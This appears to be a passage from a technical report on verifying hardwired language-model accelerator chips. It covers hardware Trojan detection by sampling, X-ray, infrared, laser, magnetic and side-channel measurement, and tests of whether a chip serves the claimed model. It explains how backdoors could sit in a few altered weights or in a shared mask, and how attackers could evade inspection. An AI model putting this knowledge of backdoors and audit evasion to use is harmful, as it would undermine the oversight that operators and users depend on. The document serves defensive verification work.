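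An attacker can make discovery less likely by altering only some of the chips. This requires a second version of at least one mask, or different processing for some of the wafers. Ashok, Turner and colleagues argue in *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) that a dishonest foundry might pay for extra masks if the target were valuable enough. Their example is a batch of smart cards for logging in to a bank, with Trojans in only a few. The foundry wouldn't need to record which cards had Trojans, because the attack could later take effect automatically in all of those cards.

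A mask for a small chip usually holds several copies of the pattern, and somebody could alter just one of them. That isn't possible with the HC1, which is so large that a mask has room for only one copy. However, its design could make separate masks cheaper to use, because a foundry could put different weights on part of a run by swapping only the masks for the two metal layers that differ between models. This could even happen by accident if the foundry made several models on the same base design.

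### How many chips to open

Suppose an attacker has altered a fraction f of a large batch. A chip picked at random is unaltered with probability 1 − f, and n such chips are all unaltered with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance that the sample includes at least one altered chip is therefore

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If 1 per cent of the chips are altered, an inspector has to open 299 to have a 95 per cent chance of including an altered one. If 0.1 per cent are altered, the number rises to 2,995.

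These figures assume that the inspector always recognises an altered chip. If inspection catches one with probability d, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − fd)ⁿ. In the 1 per cent case, the inspector would need to open 323 chips at the 92.5 per cent detection rate from the 2023 electron-microscope study, or 598 at the 50 per cent rate for replaced cells on that study's 28-nanometre chip. The formula also assumes that misses are independent. If the attacker used a replacement cell that looks identical to the original, the inspector would miss it every time, however many chips they opened.

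If at least 1 per cent of the chips in a batch were altered, a sample of 299 would include an altered chip at least 95 per cent of the time. This doesn't mean that a batch with a clean sample has a 95 per cent chance of being clean. An attacker can also alter fewer than 1 per cent of the chips. If ten chips in a batch of 300,000 were altered, a sample of 299 would include one of them only about 1 per cent of the time.

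For small batches, the inspector should use the exact hypergeometric formula, which accounts for the fact that nobody can pick the same chip twice. If K of the N chips in a batch are altered, the chance of including at least one is

1 − C(N − K, n) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The difference starts to matter when the sample is more than about a twentieth of the batch. With ten altered chips in 1,000, the inspector needs to open 258 instead of 299. With one altered chip in 100, the inspector has to open 95, which leaves five to use. For several hundred thousand chips, the two formulas differ by at most one chip in the 1 per cent case.

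Microscope time is the larger obstacle. At the 2023 study's speed, photographing one layer of 299 HC1 chips would take one microscope more than 1,000 years. Photographing a random tenth of each chip wouldn't reduce the total, because inspectors would need about ten times as many chips to find a change in one spot. Full electron-microscope inspection is therefore realistic for only one or a few chips, which is enough to look for changes in a shared mask. To find a change present in only a small part of the batch, inspectors would need a much faster method that leaves the chips usable.

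### Choosing and guarding the sample

The sampling figures hold only if the inspector chooses the chips at random from the whole batch. A seller who chooses them can hand over unaltered ones. Taking chips in the order they were packed is also risky. A standard 300-millimetre wafer has room for roughly 60 chips as large as the HC1, so 299 consecutive chips could come from five wafers and miss a change on the sixth. Drawing serial numbers at random once the batch is complete would be safer, because nobody at the foundry would know in advance which chips to leave unaltered. A large customer should sample its own deliveries, because an attacker could send all the altered chips to one buyer.

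Products with the same label can contain different chips. *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (Huang, 2023) describes an earlier survey of microSD cards sold as the same 2-gigabyte Kingston product. Dissolving the cases in acid revealed very different chips inside, and Huang suspected that some of the cards came from unauthorised production runs.

Somebody also has to guard the sampled chips between selection and inspection, or a courier could replace an altered chip with a clean one. The unopened chips need guarding too, because a chip can pass inspection and then be swapped on its way to the user. Huang describes this as a gap between the time of check and the time of use. Sampling bare chips before a board maker mounts them is cheaper than destroying finished cards, but it leaves every later step unchecked.

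### X-rays

X-ray imaging shows the most detail of the methods that don't require delayering. In ptychography, a narrow X-ray beam scans the sample in overlapping spots, and a detector records the pattern of X-rays that pass through. A computer uses the overlaps to work out a sharp image, without the lenses that limit other X-ray microscopes. Repeating the scan from many angles produces a three-dimensional picture of every layer. The method normally needs a synchrotron, a building-sized particle accelerator that produces very intense X-rays.

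Holler, Guizar-Sicairos and colleagues resolved details down to 14.6 nanometres in *High-resolution non-destructive three-dimensional imaging of integrated circuits* (2017). One sample came from an Intel processor made in a 22-nanometre process, but the team first had to cut a piece about 10 micrometres wide out of the chip, so the method was non-destructive only for that piece. The same was true in 2024, when the group set the current record of 4 nanometres on a commercial chip made in a 7-nanometre process. That sample was less than 5 micrometres across, according to EPFL's *X-ray world record*.

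Laminography, which uses a tilted arrangement, avoids cutting the chip. In the Paul Scherrer Institut's *3D imaging for planar samples with zooming*, researchers mounted a whole 16-nanometre chip, scanned a large area coarsely, then zoomed in on a small part. The close-up showed all the wiring down to the lowest layer.

In *Chip Scan*, Holler, Odstrcil and colleagues (2021) then compared part of the lowest metal layer with the layout file and confirmed that the connections matched. They also put a false wiring pattern into the layout, and their software found the mismatch automatically. A verifier needs to make this kind of comparison, but the paper demonstrates it only on a small area and gives no rates for missed changes or false alarms.

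In *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector*, Fonseca, Levine and colleagues (2026) describe a laboratory X-ray system they built at NIST that doesn't need a synchrotron. An electron microscope fires its beam at a thin layer of platinum on the back of the chip, and the platinum gives off X-rays. A new detector cut the scan from about 240 hours to just over 10, and the team estimates that a scan of under two hours would have given similar quality. But the team first thinned the chip, leaving only six circuit layers and 8.6 micrometres of silicon. Commercial X-ray machines for imaging chips typically resolve details no smaller than 300 nanometres to 1 micrometre.

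The last column of the table is a rough estimate of how long one instrument would take to cover an area the size of the HC1 at the same speed.

| Experiment | Chip's process | Resolution | Region scanned | Time | Time for 815 mm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laminography, overview | 16 nm | 500 nm | 300 × 300 µm | 30 hours | 31 years |
| Laminography, close-up | 16 nm | 19 nm | Circle 40 µm across | 60 hours | 4,400 years |
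| 2024 record | 7 nm | 4 nm | Sliver under 5 µm across | 40 hours | About 190,000 years |
| NIST laboratory instrument | 130 nm | 75–80 nm | About 25 × 10 µm | 10 hours | 3,700 years |

Stronger X-ray sources should reduce these times considerably. Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024) reports that an upgrade to the Swiss synchrotron could in theory cut the 40-hour scan to one hour. *Chip Scan* predicts that several improvements could make the usable beam 10,000 times stronger, enough to scan a square millimetre at 50-nanometre resolution in under 30 hours. At that rate, the HC1 would still take almost three years. Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues, who set the record, acknowledge in *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* (2025) that such methods are too slow for large-scale chip inspection.

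A different kind of X-ray microscope is faster because it captures its whole field of view at once. *Nano-laminography with a transmission X-ray microscope* (Nikitin, Mittone and colleagues, 2025) describes one at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. Such microscopes can complete an ordinary three-dimensional scan in minutes at a resolution of 30 to 60 nanometres. The Argonne detector covers about 43 by 32 micrometres, so the HC1 would need roughly 600,000 views. Even at one minute each, these would take more than a year of continuous scanning. The resolution might be enough for the wide upper wires that hold the HNLPU's weights, but probably not for the smallest structures on either chip.

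Reconstructing the wiring from a scan also takes computing time. Gruen, Paetzold and colleagues (*BeST*, 2026) scanned part of a commercial 40-nanometre microcontroller, thinned from the back. Small errors in the recorded beam positions ruined the usual reconstruction, which processes each viewing angle separately. Fitting all the angles to one three-dimensional model recovered the wiring, with edges about 23 nanometres wide at the spots the team measured. This took 35 hours on one Nvidia H200 processor for a region about 42 micrometres across. At that rate, the HC1 would need about 16 million processor-hours. A large AI company could supply that much computing, so synchrotron time is the scarcer resource.

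X-rays are more practical for checking a few suspicious places. At the speed of the laminography close-up, for example, scanning the HNLPU's control unit (0.02 square millimetres) would take about 16 views, or 40 days. X-rays could also show the wires and vias that hold the weights, with the layers above them still in place.

It is unclear whether a large accelerator would still work after such a scan. *LamNI* (Holler, Odstrčil and colleagues, 2020) gives the laminography instrument's maximum scan area as 12 by 12 millimetres, less than a fifth of the HC1's area. The X-rays can pass through samples up to about 100 micrometres thick, but a standard wafer is several times thicker, so an inspector would probably have to remove the chip from its package and thin it. The X-rays can also cause damage, and none of these studies describes putting a chip back into service afterwards.

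### Infrared photographs through the back

Silicon blocks visible light but becomes transparent at infrared wavelengths of about 1,000 to 1,100 nanometres. Ordinary camera sensors can detect some of this light if their infrared-blocking filter is removed. Huang's IRIS method shines infrared light through the back of a chip and photographs the reflection from the lowest metal layers. It works on a chip already soldered to a circuit board, provided the back of the silicon is exposed.

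Huang photographed several chips, including a touchscreen controller from older iPhones and a 55-nanometre processor. The best images, at about 1.1 micrometres per pixel, showed blocks of memory and the circuits around them, but not individual logic gates, which are about 0.8 micrometres tall in a 28-nanometre process. Dorschel and colleagues also identify limited resolution as the main weakness of infrared imaging.

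The advantage is speed. A picture of the whole HC1 at that scale would have about 640 million pixels, which an ordinary camera could capture in a few dozen photographs with exposures of several seconds each. An inspector could realistically photograph every chip in a batch, although the cooler that normally sits against the back of an accelerator would have to come off first. The photographs could reveal a large added circuit, or a substitute chip with a different arrangement of blocks.

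Non-destructive images could not confirm the HC1's weights, because each pixel would cover at least a dozen of them. Two HC1-type chips with different models might look identical, since they differ in only two metal layers. The HNLPU's weights would be even harder to see, because they are behind the lower wiring.

Huang proposes using the photographs together with a self-test that the designers build into the chip. A Trojan could fake a simple self-test with a few extra gates. If the result also depended on many values stored during normal operation, the Trojan would need extra memory to fake it, and enough extra memory would be visible in the photographs. Huang roughly estimates that a few bits would be enough in a 28-nanometre process, but nobody has tested this on a chip with a Trojan. More advanced processes would need more bits. The method also can't detect changes in dopants. *Chip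 Scan* suggests that X-ray fluorescence, which identifies chemical elements, could detect them, but reports no such test.

### Laser images of a paused circuit

A laser can reveal which transistors are switched on, even in an idle part of the circuit. In *Trojan Awakener*, Krachenfels, Seifert and Tajik (2021) used laser logic state imaging. They stopped the chip's clock, varied its supply voltage slightly at a regular rate, and scanned a laser across the back. The voltage changes made the reflected light flicker differently depending on whether a transistor was on or off. A Trojan shows up in these images without anyone having to find its trigger.

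Krachenfels and colleagues tested three FPGAs, two from 28-nanometre processes and one from a 20-nanometre process. They imaged the correct design, altered it, and compared a second image with the first. The method could detect a change to a single gate. But the gates of an FPGA design are settings held in memory cells, so these experiments changed stored data on unmodified silicon. They discuss using the method on chips with fixed circuits but didn't test it on one.

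An inspector would also need a reference image from a trusted chip, taken with the clock stopped at the same step. The inspector could image one chip with the laser, then delayer it and check it against the layout. If the chip matches, its laser image could serve as the reference for others.

On the HC1, the technique might be most useful for reading the rewritable memory. The same three researchers and a colleague had already used it to read a secret key from a microcontroller's SRAM, so it could perhaps show which adapter a chip had loaded. However, the HC1's transistors are much smaller than those in the FPGAs, and infrared light may not separate them. Covering a large chip would also take many images, and Huang puts the price of the microscope that Krachenfels and colleagues used at roughly a million dollars.

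### Magnetic images of a working circuit

Electric currents create magnetic fields, so extra circuitry can slightly change the field above a working chip. Ashok and colleagues measured this field with a quantum diamond microscope. They placed a thin diamond on the chip and lit it with a green laser. Certain defects in the diamond glow red, and their response to microwaves depends on the local magnetic field. A camera recorded the glow over a 4 by 4 millimetre area, with pixels about 6 micrometres wide. Covering the HC1 would take about 51 such views. Each measurement took one to five minutes, so the whole chip would take a few hours at most.

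The team tested the method on an FPGA whose package they had opened to bring the diamond closer to the silicon. Software sorted the images into groups without being told which ones came from designs with Trojans. It detected Trojans whose trigger circuits made up as little as 0.5 per cent of the logic. This is useful for a fast method, but the Trojan in HAMLOCK is far smaller and would cover about one part in 160,000 of a single 4-by-4-millimetre view. Each pixel would also cover more than 300 of the HC1's weights, so inspectors could not use the images to check any individual weight. Ashok and colleagues left tests on chips with fixed circuits to future work.

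Grouping chips by their magnetic images doesn't require a golden chip, but at least one chip in the batch must be clean. If a Trojan is in a shared mask, all the chips have it, so none stands out. Delayering one chip could reveal such a Trojan, while magnetic images of the others could show whether any of them differ from the delayered chip.

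## Power, electromagnetic and timing measurements

Engineers can sometimes compare chips without a special microscope. A working chip draws power, gives off electromagnetic signals and takes a certain time to pass a signal from one circuit to the next. Engineers can measure these side channels with an oscilloscope and suitable probes. The chip stays usable, so an inspector could in principle measure every chip in a batch.

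### How circuits and data affect the readings

A logic gate uses a small burst of energy each time its output switches between 0 and 1, and some current leaks through it even when it does nothing. UNM's *HOST Hardware Trojans III* (2017), a set of course slides from the University of New Mexico, gives a chip's power use as

P = (½CV² + QV) × f × N + IV.

Here V is the supply voltage, f is the clock frequency and N is the amount of switching in each clock cycle. C is the capacitance that a switching gate charges, Q is the charge passing straight through the gate as it switches, and I is the chip's total leakage current. Different inputs make different gates switch, so N depends on the data. Leakage depends mainly on the number of gates, so a Trojan adds to it even while dormant. An inspector can slow the clock to make leakage a larger share of total power.

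The currents also create an electromagnetic field, and a small probe mostly picks up the field from the part of the chip beneath it. Added circuitry can also affect timing. An extra gate in a signal's path delays the signal, and even a wire that only taps the signal slows it slightly, because the driving circuit has more capacitance to charge.

### Fingerprinting a batch of chips

No two chips give exactly the same readings, even if they come from the same wafer, because tiny manufacturing differences make one chip run faster or leak more current than another. Engineers call this process variation, and an inspector has to distinguish it from the effect of a Trojan.

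Agrawal, Baktir and colleagues (2007) proposed a way to do this in *Trojan Detection using IC Fingerprinting*. An inspector takes a few chips from a batch, runs the same tests on each and records a side channel such as power use. Averaging many recordings of the same chip removes most of the measurement noise. The inspector uses the remaining differences between chips to build a statistical model of normal variation, called a fingerprint, then delayers these chips and compares them with the masks to confirm that they had no Trojans. Finally, the inspector runs the same tests on the rest of the batch and flags any chip that doesn't fit the fingerprint.

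A chip can differ from clean chips even if each of its readings is within the normal range. Suppose clean chips draw between 90 and 110 units of power at one moment in a test and between 45 and 55 at another, and the first reading is always about twice the second. If a chip reads 100 and 53, both readings are within range, but together they break the pattern. Agrawal and colleagues used Karhunen-Loève expansion to find such patterns across a whole recording.

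Agrawal and colleagues tested the method on simulated encryption circuits, with process variation of up to 7.5 per cent in either direction. Some of the Trojans counted clock cycles and others were triggered by a particular value. The method could detect Trojans 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than the main circuit. They cautioned that finding even smaller ones in chips with tens or hundreds of millions of transistors would require changes to the chips' design. The HC1 has 53 billion transistors, so a Trojan 10,000 times smaller would contain about 5 million.

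### A test on manufactured chips

Mühlberghuber (2016), in *Security Considerations for VLSI-Based Symmetric Encryption Devices*, tried a similar approach on real chips. A red team added a Trojan to the layout of an encryption chip just before manufacture in a 180-nanometre process. The Trojan took up 0.5 per cent of the design and corrupted the data after a secret 30-bit sequence appeared in the chip's inputs. A blue team received eight chips without knowing which the red team had altered, and recorded the power use of each during a million encryptions with the same key and input. The recording took about two and a half hours per chip.

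At first four chips seemed to stand out, one of which was clean. After a closer look, the blue team correctly named the three altered chips. Even someone who knew there were three would have had a 1 in 56 chance of guessing them all. Principal component analysis, a statistical method, then separated the altered chips from the clean ones, both with and without known clean chips for comparison.

This is better evidence than a simulation, but the Trojan was fairly easy to measure because its trigger circuit was active whenever data arrived. The same share of the HC1 would be 265 million transistors. Mühlberghuber also warns that the analysis could flag clean chips because they came from a different wafer lot. A buyer who compared an early delivery of hardwired chips with a later one might face the same problem.

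### Why a small Trojan disappears on a large chip

A dormant Trojan would add very little to a chip's leakage power. As a rough example, suppose a chip with 53 billion transistors leaks 20 watts, and process variation typically changes this by 5 per cent, or 1 watt, from chip to chip. A Trojan of 1,000 transistors would add about 0.4 millionths of a watt if its transistors leaked as much as the others. The normal difference between two clean chips would be more than two million times as large.

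Measuring the same chip repeatedly wouldn't help, because averaging removes the instrument's noise but not the chip's own peculiarities. If every chip had the Trojan, the inspector could average many chips and compare the result with a perfect reference. But the uncertainty shrinks only with the square root of the number of chips, so the inspector would need about 7 trillion chips just to make the uncertainty as small as the Trojan's effect. Looking for patterns, as Agrawal and colleagues did, removes much of the variation that the chips share, but it would have to remove nearly all of that variation to find this Trojan.

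Gwon, Kung and colleagues likewise note in *Statistical Screening for IC Trojan Detection* that a Trojan's extra leakage is usually too small to detect and that process variation hides it. Their method selects the test inputs most likely to reveal a Trojan, and they evaluated it by mathematical analysis and simulation.

Measuring a smaller part of the chip makes a Trojan easier to detect. In a region with a million transistors, the same Trojan would make up 0.1 per cent of the circuitry, within the range that Agrawal and colleagues detected in simulation. However, the HC1 would have 53,000 such regions. An electromagnetic probe 1.25 millimetres wide, a size used in recent experiments, would cover about 80 million of the HC1's transistors at a time. The Trojan's share of the circuitry under the probe would be about an eighth of the smallest share in the 2007 simulations.

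Measuring current separately at several points on a chip can also narrow the search. The UNM slides describe a 2010 experiment by Aarestad and colleagues on 45 chips made in a 65-nanometre process. Each chip had four power connections and special test circuits that could draw extra current at thousands of positions to imitate a Trojan. The team measured all four currents, plotted them against each other in pairs, and counted a reading as a Trojan if it fell too far from the line formed by clean readings. Correcting for differences in wiring resistance let the team detect more of the imitation Trojans, but the correction required calibration circuits under each power connection. An inspector would have difficulty repeating the measurements on a finished accelerator because its package normally joins many power connections.

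A more basic problem is that side-channel methods rely on the trigger being large enough to change the chip's physical characteristics, while functional tests rely on it being simple enough to activate by accident (Trippel, Shin and colleagues, 2019, *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries*). The analog Trojan that Yang and colleagues manufactured in 2016 was both tiny and hard to activate, so the two kinds of test together could still miss it.

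### Measuring delays

A Trojan that is a tiny part of a chip can still be a noticeable part of one signal's path. Jin and Makris, in *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Path Delay Fingerprint* (2008), tested this on a simulated circuit for the DES cipher. They ran 163 test patterns and recorded the delay at each of 64 outputs, giving 10,432 delays per chip. They drew a boundary around normal behaviour using 990 simulated clean chips with ±7.5 per cent variation.

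Three of the Trojans took up only 0.13 per cent of the circuit each, and the method detected each of them in all 200 simulated chips. The fourth took up 0.76 per cent, but the method detected it in only 36 per cent of chips. The small Trojans added a gate to the path of a signal, whereas the large one only monitored a signal. The test used all the clean chips to set the boundary, so it doesn't show how often a new clean chip would fall outside it.

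This is somewhat encouraging for detecting Trojans that change a model's answer, since they have to alter a signal somewhere. But an inspector would need to measure the delays of individual paths inside the chip, which are much shorter than the time the model takes to reply. The UNM slides describe an on-chip timer with a resolution of about 25 trillionths of a second. The designers would have to include such a timer before manufacture, and an attacker might alter it too.

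### Working without a golden chip

Agrawal's method needs golden chips, which are expensive if confirming that a chip is clean means delayering it. Jin and Makris could use 990 clean chips only because they simulated the chips. An inspector with real chips might measure several hundred, delayer only one or two, and assume the others are similar.

A simulation of the trusted design can replace the golden chip. The UNM slides describe a 2016 method by Ismari and colleagues that compares simulated delays with the average delays of many real chips. Averaging tends to cancel out random variation but not a delay caused by the same Trojan in every chip. Unlike a comparison between chips in the same batch, this could reveal a Trojan in a shared mask. But the simulation has to be accurate and the design free of Trojans. For the HC1, the inspector would also need design data from Taalas.

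Other methods look for unusual behaviour within a single chip. In *Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans*, Tahghigh and Salmani (2026) recorded electromagnetic signals from an FPGA as it encrypted data with AES. They turned each recording into an image of how the signal's frequencies changed over time. A neural network reduced each image to a short list of features, and a statistical model sorted the recordings into groups. If a Trojan becomes active partway through, the later recordings should form a separate group.

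The team tested four Trojans, two that leaked the encryption key and two that turned encryption off. In a run of 1,000 inputs, the first Trojan activated about halfway through and stayed on, and the software found two clearly separate groups of recordings. The researchers knew the triggers and supplied them, which an inspector of an unfamiliar chip couldn't do. The detection rule flags a chip only if at least 20 per cent of the recordings look abnormal, but Tahghigh and Salmani expect a triggered Trojan to appear in perhaps 2 to 5 per cent of them.

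Nguyen, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *Creating a Backscattering Side Channel to Enable Detection of Dormant Hardware Trojans*, send a radio signal at the chip and measure the reflection, which changes as switching inside the chip alters its electrical impedance. They aim to detect the Trojan's connections to the circuit before its payload activates.

#### COVERT

Many measurements can detect a Trojan only if it activates, so another approach is to search for ways to activate it. *COVERT* (Hasan, Paria and colleagues, January 2026) does this for processors whose internal design the buyer can't see. It generates test programs meant to cause rare events inside a processor, because an attacker is likely to use such events as triggers. It doesn't measure a side channel itself.

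The method starts with an open-source processor whose instruction set is the same as the suspect processor's or similar to it. The researchers ran ordinary programs on it in simulation and identified signals that were rarely active. They then had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini work out which event each signal represented and write a program to cause it. If the program failed, the model received the error and tried again.

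The team ran the finished programs on simulations of two other open-source processors, treating the processors as black boxes. On the OpenRISC Marocchino, the programs triggered between 79 and 100 per cent of the rarest events, depending on the part of the processor. On the PicoRV32, they triggered 85 per cent. On the Marocchino, they also activated between about 60 and nearly 100 per cent of the triggers that required a combination of events.

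These figures give the share of possible trigger conditions that the programs produced. They are not detection rates, because an inspector would still have to notice what the Trojan did. The researchers also excluded signals that never changed while the ordinary programs ran on the first processor, though an attacker might well choose one of these because it would be even less likely to activate the Trojan by accident. COVERT acknowledges that coverage may fall on processors with features the open design lacks, such as error correction.

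COVERT would be hard to apply to the HC1 because it relies on public documentation and a comparable open design, and Taalas keeps the chip's architecture secret. Another processor in the server would be a better target.

### What fixed weights could add

The evidence above comes from encryption circuits, small processors and purpose-built test chips, not hardwired language models. There is some evidence from ordinary neural networks that the measurements depend on the weights. In 2019 Batina and colleagues recovered weights from small networks by measuring the electromagnetic emissions of the microcontrollers running them, which also shows that detailed recordings can expose a model's weights. The power figures for the split backdoors described earlier come from hardware designs, not measurements of manufactured chips.

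Fixed weights should make a chip's signature easier to reproduce. If an inspector sends the HC1 the same prompt twice, with the same adapter, an empty cache and the same choice of tokens, the same data should pass through the same circuits each time. Mühlberghuber similarly kept the key and input constant to reduce noise from changing data. Temperature and supply voltage would still have to stay steady. Li's architecture would be harder to measure because the time the chip spends waiting for the server could vary.

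Two chips with the same signature on many prompts might therefore hold the same model. Total power use would be a poor guide, because HC1-type chips with different models share the same transistors and might leak similar amounts of current. Changes in power from one prompt to the next should be more informative, because they depend on the values the circuits calculate and are less affected by how much a particular chip leaks. An inspector could plausibly distinguish two unrelated models this way. Distinguishing a model from a slightly retrained version would be harder, and an inspector would need to test chips known to hold each version to find out how often the method made mistakes.

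A small change to the weights could be harder still to detect. Thirty altered weights, as in Warnecke and colleagues' attack, would be fewer than four in every billion on the HC1. They could change the values in later layers, so their effect on the signature might be disproportionately large. But a change designed to matter only when a trigger appears might have little effect on prompts without the trigger.

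A match would be most useful as evidence that a chip was not substituted between inspection and use. An inspector could record the chip's signature before shipping and measure it again in the customer's server, after allowing for differences in the power supply and cooling. A match would not show that the chip was safe, because a chip with a backdoor in its weights or a Trojan in a shared mask would match its earlier recording, and could also match every other chip in the batch.

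## Testing from outside whether the chip runs the claimed model

An inspector can also send the chip prompts and study the replies, which leaves the chip intact and needs no microscope or probe. The replies are much better evidence of whether the chip runs the claimed model than of whether it has a hidden behaviour, because an inspector can usually detect a different model from ordinary replies, while a hidden behaviour appears only when someone supplies the trigger.

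### Replaying the chip's answers in software

The strictest identity test is exact replay. The inspector runs a software copy of the model on an ordinary computer, gives the copy and the chip the same prompts, and compares their replies token by token. The copy must use the chip's quantised (rounded) weights, because even an HC1 that contains the claimed model would often give different replies from a copy using the weights Meta published.

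A copy of the model can easily be slightly wrong. *Ankhdjet* (Pai, 2026) describes an open-source program that turns a model whose weights are all −1, 0 or 1 into the mask pattern for a ROM. Microsoft published both the rounded weights and the higher-precision training weights of one such model, BitNet 2B4T. When Pai rounded the higher-precision weights by the standard formula, 32 million of the 2,084 million rounded weights differed from Microsoft's. A replay against Pai's copy could fail even if the chip were correct.

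Arithmetic can also cause harmless mismatches. Most AI hardware uses floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of significant digits, so the order of additions can change the result. With three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, because each sum is rounded back down. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. Ordinary processors change the order according to how many requests they are handling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a Qwen model with 235 billion weights answered the same prompt 1,000 times and gave 80 different replies, although the software always chose the most likely token.

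A hardwired chip may give more consistent results, because its circuits fix the order of many additions. To match them, the software copy would still have to add in the same order and round at the same points, and Taalas hasn't published those details for the HC1. Whole-number arithmetic avoids the problem. Pai's program compares four versions of the calculation, from ordinary software to a simulation of the circuit, and requires each to match the next exactly. The simulation passed on parts of BitNet 2B4T. Pai expects the test chips, which will hold only 2,048 weights each, in 2027, so nobody has yet repeated the comparison on a finished chip.

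### What has to be the same on both sides

A chip that runs the claimed model can still fail the test if the inspector's replay differs in one setting. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) lists what a replay must specify, including the quantised weights, the scaling of intermediate values, the tokenizer, the treatment of context and the software version. For the HC1, the inspector would also have to load the same adapter as the chip, or none if the chip uses none.

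The inspector also needs to know how the chip's output tokens are chosen. A model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and software normally turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. At temperature zero, the software always picks the highest-scoring token, so the inspector doesn't need to reproduce any randomness. At other temperatures, the inspector needs the sampling method and its seed, the number that determines the random draws.

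Hidden prompts are harder to control. The seller's server may add standing instructions to the user's text or put different formatting markers around it. An inspector can control both with the card and their own server, but not through the seller's interface. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) notes that a provider could also return a stored answer to a similar earlier request.

Response speed is some evidence of the hardware in use. heise online measured almost 16,000 tokens per second on the HC1's public chatbot, while the fastest rival it listed for the same model produced about 1,900. A newly generated reply at that speed probably came from a hardwired chip, but the speed does not show which exact weights the chip contains.

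The test is more sensitive if the inspector can see the output probabilities. Suppose the software copy gives "yes" a probability of 60 per cent and "no" 30 per cent, while the chip gives "yes" 51 per cent and "no" 42 per cent. At temperature zero both write "yes", so the text shows no difference. Karvonen and colleagues found that small changes to a model's setup often left more than 95 per cent of tokens the same, so most of the text gives no direct evidence of a change. In Li's architecture the server picks each token, so it must receive the scores. It is unclear whether the HC1's interface provides them.

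### Statistical tests when exact replay fails

If harmless differences prevent an exact match, the inspector can test whether the chip and the copy differ more than two honest systems would. Gao, Liang and Guestrin did this using only text in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). They collected replies to the same prompts from a commercial service and a trusted copy, then counted the positions where two replies had the same token. If both sources run the same model, two replies from different sources should match at about as many positions as two replies from the same source.

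In simulations, the test also detected fine-tuning of Llama 3 8B more than half the time after only 42 training steps. It told unrelated models apart every time, but distinguished Llama 3.1 8B from the 70B version in only 75 per cent of trials. In summer 2024, the team tested 31 commercial services offering Llama models and found that the outputs of 11 differed from those of Meta's weights.

Karvonen and colleagues get more information from each token by fixing the random seed. In the sampling method they study, the software adds random noise to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. Anyone with the seed can reproduce the noise. Suppose the copy of the claimed model gives "cat" a score of 5.0 and "dog" 4.6, and the seed adds 0.3 and 1.1. The totals are 5.3 and 5.7, so the copy picks "dog". If the provider's output was "cat", the gap is 0.4, which small numerical errors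 might explain. If the output was a word with a total of 2.1, the gap is 3.6, which is much more suspicious. The method, Token-DiFR, averages these gaps over many tokens.

A second version, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed copies of the model's internal values. It needs far fewer tokens, but the chip would have to export those values.

| Test | Change it looked for | Data needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
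| Gao and colleagues | Quantisation or watermarking | About 250 replies of up to 50 tokens | Detected 77.4% of the time (median), with 5% false alarms |
| Karvonen and colleagues, Token-DiFR | 4-bit weights in place of 16-bit | 300 tokens | Altered batch scored higher than an honest one more than 99.9% of the time |
| Karvonen and colleagues, Token-DiFR | 8-bit numbers in the key-value cache | 10,000 tokens | Near-perfect separation with false alarms below 1% |
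| Karvonen and colleagues, Activation-DiFR | 4-bit weights in place of 16-bit | 2 tokens | Altered batch scored higher more than 99.9% of the time |

The DiFR figures in the table are for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models the team tested. On that model, Token-DiFR was less successful at detecting a rise in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1. Even with 10,000 tokens, an altered batch scored higher than an unaltered one only 77 per cent of the time, because the team had counted differences between several types of processor as normal.

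An inspector of hardwired chips would have the same difficulty deciding how much difference is normal. The best reference would be a chip already known to contain the right weights. Karvonen and colleagues suggest a cheaper option, which is to make a small deliberate change to the software copy and accept any difference up to that size.

A November 2025 test of Token-DiFR covered five public services that offered Llama 3.1 8B, the model in the HC1, using about 500,000 tokens from each at temperature zero. Two services had scores consistent with the number formats they advertised, and the other three differed more from the reference. Two of those three, Cerebras and DeepInfra, used older formatting and an older system prompt, which probably explains much of the gap. *API-TAIL* (2026) warns of the same problem. Honest providers choose different temperatures, word-repetition penalties and default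 instructions, usually without documenting them, so an auditor with a single reference can mistake these choices for a different model.

#### A server with one wrong card

The HC1's server can hold up to ten cards, so one of them could contain the wrong model while the other nine are correct. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) gives a formula for this kind of mixture. If a fraction ε of replies come from the substitute, and each of those looks wrong with probability q, the number of queries needed is

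m = ln(1/δ) / (εq),

where δ is the chance of seeing no suspicious reply at all. In one test with a small Qwen model, a 4-bit substitute gave itself away in 42 per cent of its replies. If it answered a tenth of the queries, an auditor would need about 72 for a 95 per cent chance of at least one suspicious reply. With a less suitable prompt the rate was 6 per cent, barely above the false-alarm level of about 5 per cent.

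If that false-alarm level applies to each query, 72 honest replies would include three or four that look suspicious, so the auditor would need more queries to be confident. Testing each card separately would make ε equal to 1 for the wrong card and reduce the formula's result to about seven queries.

*One Token Is Enough* (2026) uses even shorter replies. When asked to choose a number at random, language models pick some numbers more often than others, so the pattern of their one-token answers can help identify them.

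None of these papers reports a test on a hardwired chip, and nobody appears to have published a comparison of the HC1's replies with those of a software copy of its quantised weights. The experiments also involved large changes to the models, because quantisation alters most of a model's weights. The results don't show that the same tests would detect 30 altered weights among 8 billion.

### Checksums and proofs

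A designer could give the chip a command that calculates a checksum of its weights, such as a SHA-256 hash. This could catch accidental errors, such as the foundry using another model's masks. But a chip designed to deceive could store the expected 256-bit answer and return it without reading any weights.

An inspector could ask the chip to hash the weights together with a new random number each time, so that a stored answer would be wrong. A correct reply would show that the chip has access to the claimed weights, but not that it uses them to answer prompts. If the chip signed its reply with a secret key, the inspector would know which chip sent the reply, but not whether the reply was true.

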